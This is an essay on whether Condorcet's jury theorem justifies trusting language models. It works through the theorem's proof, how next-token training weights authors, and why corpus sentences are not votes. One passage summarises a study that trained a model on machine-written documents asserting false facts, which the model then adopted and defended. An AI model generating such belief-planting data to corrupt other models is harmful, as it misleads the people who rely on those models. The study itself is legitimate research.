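# Condorcet's jury theorem and why a language model trained on text is not a jury

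## The jury theorem and the claim that a language model is a wise crowd

Condorcet's jury theorem is a result in probability theory about groups that decide by majority vote. If the members vote independently on a yes-or-no question, and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority is more likely to be right than a single member, and its reliability approaches certainty as the group grows. The French mathematician and philosopher Nicolas de Condorcet published the result in 1785, and *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) calls it probably the first mathematical analysis of a form of "wisdom of the crowds". Philosophers have since used it to defend democracy, and computer scientists use it to explain why several mediocre classifiers, voting together, can make a good one.

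More recently, some writers have applied the idea to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They argue that if a large crowd of fallible people is collectively reliable, a model trained on text written by millions of people should be reliable too. Whether that follows depends on what the theorem requires.

### The theorem and its proof

Take n voters, with n odd so that there are no ties, and one question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each voter gives the correct answer with the same probability p, which is the voter's competence, and p is above 1/2. The voters are also independent: one voter's being right or wrong does not change the probability that another is right. The group adopts whichever answer gets more than half the votes. This is the modern form, which Dietrich and Spiekermann, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury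 Theorems* (2021), credit to later authors, since Condorcet's own text does not follow modern mathematical conventions. The probability that the majority is correct is

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

Each term is the probability that exactly k voters are right. The product of the powers is the probability of one particular pattern of k right and n − k wrong votes, and the binomial coefficient is the number of such patterns. The sum runs over every k that makes a majority.

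With p = 0.6 and three voters, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.648, a modest gain over a single voter's 0.6. That probability rises to 0.75 with 11 voters and 0.98 with 101, though each voter is still right with probability 0.6.

Why does the figure keep rising? Shteingart, Marom and colleagues (2020), in *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, give a short proof, which works by adding two voters at a time. Two extra votes can change the outcome only when the existing group is split by a single vote. If the correct side leads by one, the newcomers overturn it only when both are wrong. If the correct side trails by one, they rescue it only when both are right. Writing n = 2m + 1 and subtracting the losses from the gains leaves

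$$P_{n+2} - P_n = \binom{n}{m}\,[p(1-p)]^{m+1}\,(2p-1)$$

Going from one voter to three at p = 0.6, this comes to 0.24 × 0.2 = 0.048, which is the step from 0.6 to 0.648. Unless voters are always right or always wrong, every factor except the last is positive, so the product has the same sign as 2p − 1. Each new pair of voters therefore makes the majority more likely to be right if p is above 1/2, makes no difference if p is exactly 1/2, and makes the majority less likely to be right if p is below 1/2. At p = 0.4, a single voter is right 40 per cent of the time, the majority in a group of 11 about 25 per cent, and the majority in a group of 101 about 2 per cent.

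The limit follows from the law of large numbers, the theorem that the average of many independent trials settles near its expected value. As n grows, the share of correct votes settles near p. If p is 0.6, close to 60 per cent of the votes in a very large group are correct, which is a majority. By the same argument, if p is 0.4, a very large group is almost surely wrong. For p above 1/2, Shteingart and colleagues also derive that the chance of a wrong majority is at most 4p(1 − p)/(n(2p − 1)²), which is 24/n at p = 0.6. This bound goes to zero as n grows, but it is loose. For 101 voters it allows an error of 0.24, when the true error is about 0.02.

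The number of voters a group needs to be reliable depends heavily on how far p lies above 1/2. With 101 voters, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time at p = 0.6 but only about 58 per cent of the time at p = 0.51. At p = 0.51, it takes roughly 10,000 voters to reach 98 per cent.

Shteingart and colleagues also report that if the two answers are equally likely before anyone votes, then under Condorcet's assumptions no other way of combining the votes makes fewer errors than a simple majority. Because all voters are equally competent and independent, each vote is evidence of the same strength, log(p/(1 − p)) in log odds, so counting votes is equivalent to adding up the evidence. Giving votes equal weight therefore serves accuracy as well as fairness, though its optimality depends on the assumptions about the voters.

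### Larger groups and infallible groups

The theorem has two conclusions. The first is that larger groups are more reliable than smaller ones, and the second is that groups become infallible in the limit as their size increases. Dietrich and Spiekermann defend the first as the better statement of the wisdom of crowds and regard the second as untenable, even as an idealisation.

Dietrich and Spiekermann conclude that the theorem's two premises, independence and competence, are almost never justified together, mainly because voters share evidence and assumptions. Jurors hear the same witnesses, speak the same language and bring many of the same assumptions. If a witness lies convincingly, most of the jurors will be wrong, and so will most of ten thousand more who hear the same witness. Among cases with the same shared circumstances, such as this witness giving this testimony, the jurors' remaining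 errors may well be independent. But in cases with a convincing liar, jurors are more often wrong than right, so the competence premise fails. Describing the circumstances more loosely can make competence plausible again, but then the jurors' errors are correlated.

Dietrich and Spiekermann have a second reason to doubt that large groups are infallible, and it would hold even for ideal reasoners. All the available evidence may still leave a question open, and then a verdict that depends on the evidence cannot match the truth every time, however many people contribute to it. This problem doesn't arise for mathematical questions, since logic settles the answer, but a large body of mathematicians can still be misled. In the best case for infallibility that they consider, every voter privately generates new evidence, as when many doctors each run a separate test on the same patient. Even then,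 something about the patient's physiology might throw off every test.

With weaker premises, they prove a theorem in which larger groups are more accurate, but their accuracy levels off below certainty. They also remark that if a theorem concludes that a group is infallible, that might be a reason to doubt its premises, which applies with some force to language models.

The first conclusion, that bigger groups do better, also requires everyone to be equally competent. If two voters with p = 0.6 join a single expert with p = 0.9, the majority of the three is right with probability 0.79, which is worse than the expert alone. Dietrich and Spiekermann treat unequal competence as the main threat to this conclusion. The repairs they discuss assume either that members are chosen without regard to competence or that nobody knows who the competent ones are.

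### The conditions

For anyone who wants to apply the theorem outside a jury room, five conditions need checking:

- The question has two possible answers, and one of them is correct. The correctness has to be independent of the procedure: if "correct" simply meant "what the majority chose", the theorem would be empty.
- The voters are independent. This is a condition on how their successes and failures go together, so a secret ballot does not secure it. Two people who never met may still have read the same misleading newspaper.
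- Each voter is competent, with p above 1/2 and the same for all. The relevant p is for the question at hand, or for a class of questions like it. General intelligence or education is at best a proxy.
- Each person has one vote, all votes count equally, and the majority wins.
- Each voter has given a judgment on the question.

Independence and competence are assumptions about the voters, and they can be false however carefully the election is run. Equal votes and majority decision are parts of the voting rule, so whoever runs the vote can ensure them by counting properly. The requirement that there be two possible answers is an assumption about the question.

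Textbook statements of the theorem do not list the last condition because it holds trivially in a courtroom or a polling station, where a person who has not voted is not one of the n. The theorem still depends on it, since "voter i is correct" means that voter i's vote matches the correct answer, which requires a vote. The condition stops being trivial when someone proposes to collect the votes from text that people wrote for other purposes.

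### What a language model is

A language model is a statistical model of text. Its developers assemble a body of training text, the corpus, and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They then adjust the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, so that it gives high probability to each token in the corpus given the tokens before it, which are called the context. This procedure is next-token training. To write, the model picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the context and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how strongly it favours the most probable tokens. *GPTs and Hallucination* (Waldo and Boussard, 2024) cites outside guesses of about 13 trillion training tokens and 1.75 trillion parameters for OpenAI's GPT-4. Its example of how a model completes text is the sentence "grass is green", which a model gets right because "green" is the most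 common word after "grass is" in its corpus, regardless of the actual colour of grass. In post-training, developers then adjust the model further using human ratings of its answers, checked answers or written examples. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of people who supply such ratings in the tens of thousands. Many systems also generate written reasoning before they give an answer.

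### The wise-crowd argument

Few of the writers who compare a model with a crowd set the reasoning out in steps. Put together from what they do write, it goes roughly like this:

1. A very large number of people wrote the corpus.
2. Training aggregates what they wrote.
3. Aggregation cancels out individual errors.
4. So the model's answer deserves the kind of trust that the verdict of a large crowd deserves.

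The first premise is the least controversial. Farrell and colleagues give the example of someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application and is thereby dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and millions of other letter writers. Writers disagree somewhat about which people matter most. The blog post *Wisdom of the crowds, or lowest common denominator?* (2024) reproduces a remark that "asking an AI" really means asking the average data labeler, one of the people whose answers developers use for training, in a "distilled" form. The speaker meant the remark to be deflating. It also points to an ambiguity in talk of crowds, because Condorcet's majority is supposed to be more accurate than its average member. A system that reproduced the typical answer of a typical contributor would be right with probability p, and adding contributors would not make it more accurate.

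Farrell and colleagues again make the most developed case for the second premise. They compare language models with markets, bureaucracies and elections. A price condenses what many buyers and sellers know into one number, and an election condenses scattered opinions into a result. Both summaries discard most of the detail, and nobody can reconstruct it from them. On this view, a language model does something similar for written culture. This seems a fair description of the technology, and it gives the word "aggregates" some meaning.

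It does not establish the argument's third premise, though, and Farrell and colleagues do not use it that way. They hold that these models have no conception of truth and falsity, and they expect the models to be most accurate about situations that are common in the training data and least accurate about rare or new ones. A summary of many people's information can be very useful and still be wrong about what one wants to know, and their examples include summaries that failed. Before 2008, central banks reduced the financial economy to a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where instability was building up.

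Condorcet's reasoning enters with the third premise. The most explicit defence of that premise is Owain Evans's *How do LLMs give truthful answers?*, a dialogue from when GPT-4 and Claude 3 were current models. Evans adapts a simplified picture from Andrew Trask, in which the model has memorised its training documents. Given a factual question, the model looks for passages that resemble the question, and each passage votes for the answer that follows it in its document. Passages that resemble the question more closely get heavier votes. The model's answer is the "majority vote", and wrong answers tend to "cancel out" or lose to the correct one. Post-training would then change the weights so that the kinds of sources that led to truthful answers count for more.

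Evans offers the voting picture as a loose analogy and labels parts of the essay as speculation. He says the picture is inaccurate because models can do some reasoning of their own even without writing out the steps, such as when they solve elementary arithmetic problems that no document contains. Evans also grants that ways of pooling human judgments mostly fail when everyone shares a strong bias. He defends the fairly limited claim that a model that pools many human answers, with attention to context, can beat most non-experts on most questions. He argues that the popular comparison with a parrot that repeats one person's words is therefore misleading.

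That limited claim is plausible, but it differs considerably from Condorcet's theorem. In Evans's picture, the documents are the voters, and their votes are unequal by design. A rule that gives better-informed voters more weight can outperform a simple count. But the theorem's guarantee covers equal votes from independent voters with the same competence, so anyone who changes the rule needs a separate argument that the new weights track accuracy. Much therefore depends on the author weights, the share of a model's prediction in a given context that comes from each author's text.

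Evans mentions one system that fits this picture more literally. RETRO, a model from the AI company DeepMind, retrieves the passages most similar to its input from a large database and uses them to make its predictions. It predicted the next token about as well as OpenAI's GPT-3 with 25 times fewer parameters. This is decent evidence that consulting similar passages can do much of what a language model does. But the comparison measured how well the systems predict text, which can include correctly predicting a common misconception.

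Waldo and Boussard come closest to concluding that a language model is a wise crowd. They describe a long shift in how people decide what to believe, from the authority of experts to crowdsourcing on sites such as Wikipedia and Reddit, and they present language models as the next step. They argue that a model's most likely answer should be about as accurate as a crowdsourced one, because the model is "trained on everyone's answer to every question". Their argument rests on the view that people mostly use words to describe the world and mostly try to do it accurately, since their words would otherwise be useless. Waldo and Boussard acknowledge that people also tell stories, argue and mislead, and that the corpus includes this text too. So they predict that models will do well where there is plenty of text and a general consensus, and badly on obscure or controversial subjects.

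Waldo and Boussard tested the prediction by putting five prompts to four systems (Llama, ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4 and Google Gemini) every week from late March to late April 2024. One prompt asked for two papers on the polarization of ferroelectrics, a specialised topic in materials science. All four systems produced citations in the correct format, but the complete citations were rarely accurate. ChatGPT-4 sometimes named researchers who had written papers together, though not the paper in question. When asked to describe climate change in three words, ChatGPT-4 once included "solvable". Waldo and Boussard think some scientists would dispute that word, but it does reflect the wider discussion on the internet.

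They read the results as support for their hypothesis, but five prompts are little evidence, and there was no human crowd to compare the systems with. A bigger problem is that almost any account of language models predicts that the models do better where the corpus is more informative. The experiment was not designed to distinguish a wise crowd from a system that repeats whatever people write most often, and the results fit both equally well, since repeating popular opinion gives accurate answers when that opinion is accurate.

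Waldo and Boussard describe crowdsourcing as a discussion in which participants argue with each other, vote answers up or down, and give more say to people with a good reputation. Wikipedia may well owe its reliability to those practices. The reliability of Condorcet's jurors comes instead from the number of separate judgments, without discussion or extra weight for reputation. Anyone who argues that models are wise because crowds are wise has to choose one of these mechanisms and show that it is present in the model's training.

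Some researchers who are hopeful about language models also warn of their risks. The Max Planck Society's *How can we make the best possible use of large language models* presents an article by 28 scientists on how these models can help or harm collective intelligence, the ability of groups to deliberate and solve problems together. One risk is that a model's answers may leave out minority views and so give readers a false sense of agreement. This matters to anyone who treats an answer as a verdict, because the answer doesn't show how divided the views behind it were. A jury returns the same verdict whether it splits 51 to 50 or 101 to 0, but the two votes are very different evidence.

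Applied literally, the jury theorem would also imply that language models are far more reliable than they are. If a million authors voted independently on a question, each with a probability p of only 0.51 of being right, the chance of a wrong majority would be smaller than one in 10⁸⁰. Models make mistakes far more often than that, so for many questions at least one of the theorem's conditions must fail. A defender of the argument can reply that the mistakes cluster on obscure questions, where few people wrote anything, and on controversial ones, where authors may be no better than chance. That seems right, but it means that the size of the corpus alone is no reason to trust a model, and that anyone who appeals to the crowd has to check the conditions for the kind of question at hand.

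No single published work seems to make the full case against the argument by comparing each of the theorem's conditions with what next-token training does to a corpus. Parts of that case appear in separate literatures. Philosophers and social choice theorists have studied voters who share evidence or copy an opinion leader, mostly with elections and committees in mind. Machine-learning researchers have studied what training computes and which errors models take over from their sources, usually without reference to Condorcet. The closest recent work is *Consensus is Not Verification* (2026), which reports that the errors of language models are highly correlated, both within and across model families, and that this violates the independence that crowd wisdom needs. The voters in that work are the models themselves, so the correlation it reports does not settle whether the people who wrote the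 corpus form a jury.

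## How next-token training weights the people who wrote the text

Condorcet's majority rule gives each voter one vote. Next-token training has no voting rule, but it minimises a loss from which one can work out how much each author's text counts towards an answer.

### The loss, author by author

At every position in the corpus, the model gives some probability to the token that actually comes next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities:

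$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log q(x_t \mid c_t)$$

Here T is the number of tokens in the corpus, x_t is the token at position t, c_t is its context, and q is the model's probability. A token adds nothing to the loss if the model gave it probability 1, and a lot if the model gave it a probability near 0.

Every token has the same coefficient, 1/T. If each token has one author, the sum splits up by author:

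$$L = \sum_a \frac{T_a}{T}\, L_a$$

where T_a is the number of tokens that author a wrote and L_a is the average loss on those tokens. An author's share of the weight in the loss is therefore their share of the tokens. Someone who wrote one per cent of the corpus gets one per cent of the weight, whether they are one of a hundred authors or one of a million. The grouping is only bookkeeping, though. No variable for the author appears in the objective, and one could group the same tokens by country or by day of the week without changing anything about training.

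A language model's answer depends on its probabilities in one particular context, and most of what anyone writes is about something else. An author's influence on that answer is therefore not proportional to how much they wrote in total.

### Author weights

Fix a context c, such as "The capital of Australia is". Let N_a(c) be the number of times author a wrote c, and let f_a(y|c) be the fraction of those times that the author continued it with y.

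Suppose first that only two continuations ever occur, the first n₁ times and the second n₂ times, counting all authors together. If the model gives the first one probability q, the part of the loss that concerns this context is proportional to

$$-n_1\log q - n_2\log(1-q)$$

The derivative is zero when n₁/q = n₂/(1 − q), which gives q = n₁/(n₁ + n₂). The loss is lowest when the model's probability equals the relative frequency in the corpus, and the same is true for any number of continuations. A predictor that could set its probabilities separately for every context would match the frequencies everywhere. Since author a contributes N_a(c) f_a(y|c) occurrences of y, this ideal predictor gives y the probability

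$$q^*(y\mid c) = \frac{\sum_a N_a(c)\, f_a(y\mid c)}{\sum_a N_a(c)}$$

The formula also holds for answers of several tokens, because the frequencies multiply along the answer and the intermediate counts cancel.

The weight of author a is N_a(c) divided by the sum of N_b(c) over all authors b, which is the probability that a wrote an occurrence of the context picked at random from the corpus. Total volume matters only through N_a(c), which is the author's total volume times the rate at which the context appears in their writing. Someone who has published ten million words and mentioned Australia's capital once has the same weight here as someone whose only published sentence is about it. People who never wrote about it have weight zero.

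*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) derives a special case of this average. It assumes that all the experts who produce the training data face the same inputs and that each of the k experts is equally likely to supply the answer, so every weight is 1/k and each person gets one vote. It leaves unequal weights to later work. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covers them by replacing 1/k with the probability that a given input came from a given expert, which is the same as the author weight.

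Abreu and colleagues also prove that the average of two experts can beat both of them only if each tends to have more weight on the questions where they are more accurate. They give the example of lawyers, who comment on legal questions more often than other people do. This seems a reasonable guess about many technical subjects, but it depends on who chooses to write about what, and the loss does not guarantee it.

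### A worked example

Suppose that one author writes "The capital of Australia is Sydney" in eight separate posts. Three others each write once that it is Canberra, which is correct, and a fifth author writes a long novel that never mentions the subject. With seven tokens to a post and 100,000 to the novel, the figures come out like this:

| Author | Text | Share of all tokens | Author weight after "The capital of Australia is" |
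|---|---|---|---|
| First | Eight posts that say Sydney | 0.06% | 8/11 |
| Second, third and fourth | One post each that says Canberra | 0.007% each | 1/11 each |
| Fifth | A novel | 99.9% | 0 |

The ideal predictor gives Sydney a probability of 8/11, or about 0.73, although three of the four people who answered the question were right. At a temperature near zero, it would answer "Sydney" nearly every time. A majority vote among the four would choose Canberra by three to one.

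Training would also move a model away from the fair count of one vote per person if it started there. A predictor that matched the vote of the four people, assigning 1/4 to Sydney and 3/4 to Canberra, would have an average loss of 1.09 (in natural logarithms) on the eleven tokens that follow the context. The ideal predictor's average loss is 0.59. A model can therefore lower its loss by giving more weight to people who wrote more often, and it will do so in any context where those people disagreed with the others.

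If the cities were swapped, the prolific author would be right, and the same arithmetic would let one well-informed person outweigh three mistaken ones. Either way, the number of people who agree can't justify the result, because that number enters the formula only through how many times they wrote.

### How developers change the weights

The derivation gives every token the same coefficient, and so does most current training. Developers usually join short documents and cut long ones to fill sequences of a fixed length, then train with the ordinary loss, as *SkyLadder* (2025) describes. *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (2026) puts over 95 per cent of training tokens in sequences of at most 8,192 tokens, each of which may hold several documents or a slice from the middle of one. Because full sequences are equally long, averaging within each sequence first gives the same result as averaging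 over all tokens at once.

The technical report *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026), on a model for text and images, describes weighting each training example in proportion to n^α, where n is its number of tokens. Every token counts equally when α = 1, and every example counts equally, regardless of length, when α = 0. The developers used α = 1 until the last stage of training, which works with sequences of up to 256,000 tokens, then switched to α = 1/2 so that very long examples would not dominate. With α = 1/2, an example 100 times as long as another counts 10 times as much. The last stage covered 350 billion of the 15.2 trillion training tokens, about 2 per cent.

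The effect of such a rule on the Sydney example depends on how the first author's eight sentences are divided into documents. Suppose they stand in a single document, and ignore the effect of earlier sentences on later ones. Sydney's probability is then 0.73 with α = 1, 0.49 with α = 1/2 and 0.25 with α = 0. The last figure matches the vote of the four people, but only because each of them wrote one document. If the author spreads the eight sentences over eight posts, all three values of α give 0.73, because the rule weights each document without regard to who wrote it.

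Developers may not always notice they are making this choice. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning in post-training, says most people do not know they are choosing between averaging over tokens and averaging over sequences.

Decisions about which text to keep, and how often to repeat it, probably have larger effects. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes reducing about 101 trillion tokens of English web text to 6.7 trillion by removing duplicates and filtering for quality. Training used the average token of code 2.3 times, of science and technical text 2.1 times, of English web text 1.5 times and of web text in other languages 0.7 times. Within English web text, the developers sorted documents into twenty tiers by a quality score and repeated the best ones about twice. *Olmo 3* (2025) similarly describes one procedure for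 setting the balance between topics and another for setting the balance between better and worse documents within a source.

These choices multiply each document's contribution to N_a(c) by a factor. If the developers used the tier with the three Canberra posts twice and the tier with the Sydney posts once, Sydney's probability would fall from 8/11 to 8/14, or 0.57. If the filter removed the Sydney posts, it would fall to zero. A defender of the wise-crowd argument can fairly say that developers weight better sources more heavily, but the classifiers score the quality of whole documents, and a well-written page can get the capital of Australia wrong. The factor also applies to each document rather than each person, so people who write more often still have more influence.

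### Generalising across contexts

A language model that followed the formula literally would be useless. Most contexts longer than a sentence or two occur in the corpus once or never. The model would repeat the only continuation it had seen for a context that occurred once, and it would have no basis for predicting what follows a new one. Real models have far too few parameters to store separate probabilities for each context, so they have to reuse what they learned in one context when predicting in another. This reuse also lets them answer new questions.

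Text about related matters therefore shifts the prediction. Someone who wrote that the Australian parliament meets in Canberra, and never used the word "capital", has zero weight under the formula, but their text would probably make a real model more likely to answer correctly. A novel about ministers and ambassadors in Sydney might make a correct answer less likely. This brings the result closer to Owain Evans's picture of votes weighted by resemblance, and it means that a simple count can't give an author's weight in a real model.

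Planting contradictions in training data gives some idea of how far real models' probabilities depart from the frequencies in that data. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) reports on four models fine-tuned on conflicting answers to the same questions. The two answers ended up with nearly equal probabilities, for instance 0.43 and 0.41 in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model. The formula predicts this for answers that occur equally often.

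Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether language models favour correct answers more than their frequency in the training text would explain. He trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He measured the probability a model gave the correct solution as a share of the total it gave that solution and every wrong one his error generator could have produced. A model that only matched frequencies would score 50 per cent. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters scored 59 per cent, while smaller ones scored below 50, partly because they spread probability over wrong solutions that never occurred in the corpus. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, models scored between 43.5 and 48.8 per cent, and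 Krestnikov attributes the shortfall to the wrong solutions being slightly shorter.

So the models modestly favoured correct solutions over haphazard errors, but not over errors as regular as the truth. One other false rule, which altered only the first step of a calculation, did lose to the correct solution, and Krestnikov has no tested explanation for the difference. In larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, he made it possible to learn which wrong answer would appear, and the score fell from 5 points above one half to 7 points below. These are small models and artificial problems, and a large model has many more related facts to draw on. Still, the results suggest that generalisation favours whatever fits a learnable pattern. Correct answers often fit one because facts about the world are consistent with each other, but a systematic error can fit one too.

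### The kind of author

The prompt can also change the weights. Suppose the eight Sydney posts begin with "fyi guys", while the three Canberra posts read like entries in a school atlas. A predictor that ignores style has an average loss of 0.59 on the name of the city, as before. One that uses style can give Sydney probability 1 after "fyi guys" and Canberra probability 1 in an atlas entry, reducing its loss to zero. The objective contains no author variable, but a model can lower its loss by estimating from the context what kind of person is writing. In the formula, the opening words are part of c, so N_a(c) counts only the times author a wrote in that style.

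*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) argued that language models infer properties of the person likely to have produced the text so far, and that these inferences influence how they continue it. Chess provides a clean test because players have numerical ratings. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained a model only to predict the next character in records of 16 million online games. He trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's internal activations, to tell players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050. The probe was right 90.5 per cent of the time, compared with 69.3 per cent for a probe on the same kind of network with random parameters.

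The model's estimate of the players' skill also affects its moves. In games that began with 20 random moves, the model beat a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish 16.7 per cent of the time. When Karvonen added a vector for high skill to the activations, it won 43.2 per cent of the time. He suggests that the random opening may have led the model to continue as though both players were weak. If that is right, the model played below its ability because of the opening.

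In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in Maia-2, a chess model that takes the players' ratings as an input and predicts human moves, including mistakes. They collected over a million positions in which the predicted move changes from a blunder to the best move as the stated rating rises. In these positions, the model, with the same parameters, chose the best move 14.4 per cent of the time for players rated below 1200 and 89.4 per cent of the time for those rated 1800 to 1999. Because the positions were selected for showing this change, the figures show how large the effect can be but not how common it is. When Maia-2 predicts a blunder for a weak player, its training rewards that prediction because the blunder is the more likely move.

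For factual questions the evidence is less direct. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) proposes that truthful writers share recognisable features, and that a model infers from the context whether it is continuing the text of a truthful or an untruthful group. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) observe that standard training treats all documents as equivalent samples. For the first 90 per cent of training, they put each document's web domain in front of it. After training, they could steer the model by putting a domain in front of a question. On a test of common-sense knowledge it scored 60.9 per cent with the domain of a trivia site, 53.6 per cent with that of the message board 4chan and 54.7 per cent with none. They trained each model only once, but the 7-point gap is between scores from the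 same parameters on the same questions, with domains that point to different groups of writers.

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023) reports that a model can learn which sources to rely on through ordinary next-token training. The researchers marked definitions with one of two tags, and only the definitions with the first tag were consistent with the rest of the training text. When they later trained the model on new definitions, it absorbed more from those with the first tag. This is probably the best evidence that weights can come to track reliability without anyone arranging it. However, the sources carried visible labels, which most of a corpus lacks, and "reliable" here meant useful for predicting other text. A source that repeats a popular mistake is useful in that sense wherever other documents repeat it too.

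Style is also becoming a weaker clue to who made a claim. For Youtu-VL 2.0, a model rewrote web pages that the quality filter had rejected, using randomly chosen personas and keeping the content. This produced 500 billion tokens of clean text. A dubious claim from a badly written page can now read as if a careful expert wrote it.

In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah argue that next-token training produces a model that can simulate many characters, and that post-training refines one of them, the helpful assistant. They are unsure how complete this account is. If it is roughly right, a chatbot's answer reflects what such an assistant would plausibly write, and people whose writing resembles the assistant's have more weight than raw counts would give them. That may well make answers more accurate, since helpful and knowledgeable people tend to write that way. Any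 such gain would owe little to the size of the crowd, because it comes from giving most of the crowd less weight.

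## Whether a sentence in the corpus is a judgment

Nobody had asked the four people in the Sydney example a question. They wrote their sentences for their own reasons, but the example described the sentences as answers, and the calculation of author weights treated each one as a vote.

A vote in the jury theorem is one person's answer to a question they have been asked, and it must be their own judgment of what is true. Everyone in the group gives exactly one answer, whether or not the question interests them.

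### Sentences that are not votes

Each row of the table below describes a different person. The last column shows what that person's text adds to a count of the words that follow "the capital of Australia is".

| What the person writes | Their answer if someone asked | Added to the count |
|---|---|---|
| A novel in which a confused tourist declares, "The capital of Australia is Sydney" | Canberra | One for Sydney |
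| A news report that quotes a politician making the same mistake | Canberra | One for Sydney |
| A sarcastic reply: "Sure, and the capital of Australia is Sydney" | Canberra | One for Sydney |
| A correction: "It's a myth that the capital of Australia is Sydney" | Canberra | One for Sydney |
| "The capital of Australia is Sydney" in 2009, and the same sentence with "Canberra" in 2019 | Canberra | One for each |
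| Nothing, though they know the answer | Canberra | Nothing |

All six people would answer "Canberra", but the count is five to one for Sydney.

Language models use much more context than those five words, which helps a lot with corrections and clearly labelled fiction. Context helps less when the clue comes after the claim. In "The capital of Australia is Sydney, or so my uncle thinks", the disclaimer follows "Sydney", so it isn't in the context the model uses when learning to predict that word.

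Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, describe similar trouble with Knext, an older program that parsed sentences and extracted general claims from them. Knext found the claim that the Earth may revolve around the Sun 327 times, and the claim that the Sun may revolve around the Earth 126 times. They suggest that claims like the second can come from a denial that the program misread, or from an inaccurate or fantastical text. Language models surely handle denials better than Knext did, but the example shows why counting sentences is not the same as counting opinions.

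An election counts only what voters think on the day, while a corpus keeps what people wrote before they changed their minds. Even a sentence that was correct when written can mislead later, because the correct answer can change. Gordon and Van Durme point out that text naming George Bush as president remained very common after Barack Obama had taken office.

It is hard to say who the voters are when a page is jointly written. Suppose a hundred people have edited an encyclopedia article, most of them to fix commas or add links. The sentence about the capital may have had one author and a few readers who saw no reason to change it. One could count the page as a single vote by a committee, which the theorem permits if the committee has some probability of being right. But then the number of voters is the number of pages, and the millions of people who worked on them no longer count separately.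 If a page is unsigned, nobody can check whether its author has already voted elsewhere.

Machine-written text may not express anyone's judgment. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) had a language model write news articles, textbook passages and other documents that treated a false claim as true. One claim was that people typically bake cakes at 450 °F, when the usual temperature is 350 °F. For each claim, they trained Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, on 40,000 of these documents mixed with as many ordinary web pages. The model then tended to rely on the false claim in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, and usually defended it when another model argued against it. The effect was weaker for claims that contradict basic science, such as a false law of gravity.

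That experiment shows that text can change a model's answers even when no person holds the belief it expresses. The 40,000 documents made up half of the training text in a short extra round of training, so we can infer little from the result about the effect of stray machine-written pages among trillions of tokens.

Plenty of text comes much closer to being a vote. Someone who writes in a travel guide that Canberra is the capital of Australia would almost certainly say the same if asked. Reference works, textbooks and ordinary explanations contain many sentences like this, and they clearly express judgments. But the people who wrote them chose to do so, and the theorem also requires answers from people who did not write anything on the question.

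### What people leave unsaid

Nearly everyone is silent on nearly every question (the last row of the table). If silence were random, it would do little harm, because a random sample of voters is still a jury, just a smaller one. But people tend to write what is notable and leave out what they expect their readers to know. Gordon and Van Durme use the term "reporting bias" for the resulting gap between reality and its description in text.

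In about a trillion words of web text from around 2006, "murdered" appeared 2.8 million times, "breathed" 725,000 times and "hugged" 610,000 times. "Was late" appeared about 15 times as often as "was on time". Plane crashes were mentioned more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes, although a motorcycle was about 650 times as likely to crash per mile travelled. Knext, run on a different collection of texts, extracted the claim that a person may have eyes almost a million times and the claim that a person may have a spleen fewer than 1,600 times.

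Gordon and Van Durme give two reasons for the pattern. One is that speakers follow the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, which is to be as informative as necessary and no more, so they leave out what the listener can already infer. The other is that some subjects interest people more than others. The bias also depends on genre, since a sports page and a financial newspaper leave out different things.

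These counts compare text with the world, while the jury theorem concerns what people would answer. In these cases, comparing text with people's answers would give much the same result, because nobody believes that murder is more common than breathing. The missing sentences are often those on which a vote would be nearly unanimous.

Gordon and Van Durme also describe an earlier evaluation of Knext, in which judges rated 480 of its claims. Claims that the program had found at least twice received higher ratings than those it had found once, but the average rating stayed about the same with further appearances. If each appearance had been an independent and competent vote, the ratings should have kept improving.

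A short calculation shows how selective silence can reverse a majority. Suppose a share p of people would answer a question correctly. Those people write their answer down with probability r, and the people who are wrong write theirs down with probability w. Among those who write, the share who are right is

$$\frac{pr}{pr + (1-p)w}$$

Suppose 90 per cent of people are right about a question but only 1 per cent of them write about it, while 10 per cent of those who are wrong do. The share of writers who are right is then 0.009/(0.009 + 0.010), or 47 per cent, so most writers are wrong. Something like this seems plausible for conspiracy theories, since someone who thinks the Moon landings were fake has a reason to write about them, while someone who accepts them rarely does.

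Silence can also help. If only 40 per cent of people are right but they are twice as likely to write as the others, 57 per cent of those who write are right. This could easily happen on technical subjects, where people who know nothing mostly keep quiet. The theorem does not show which case applies, because it assumes that everyone votes.

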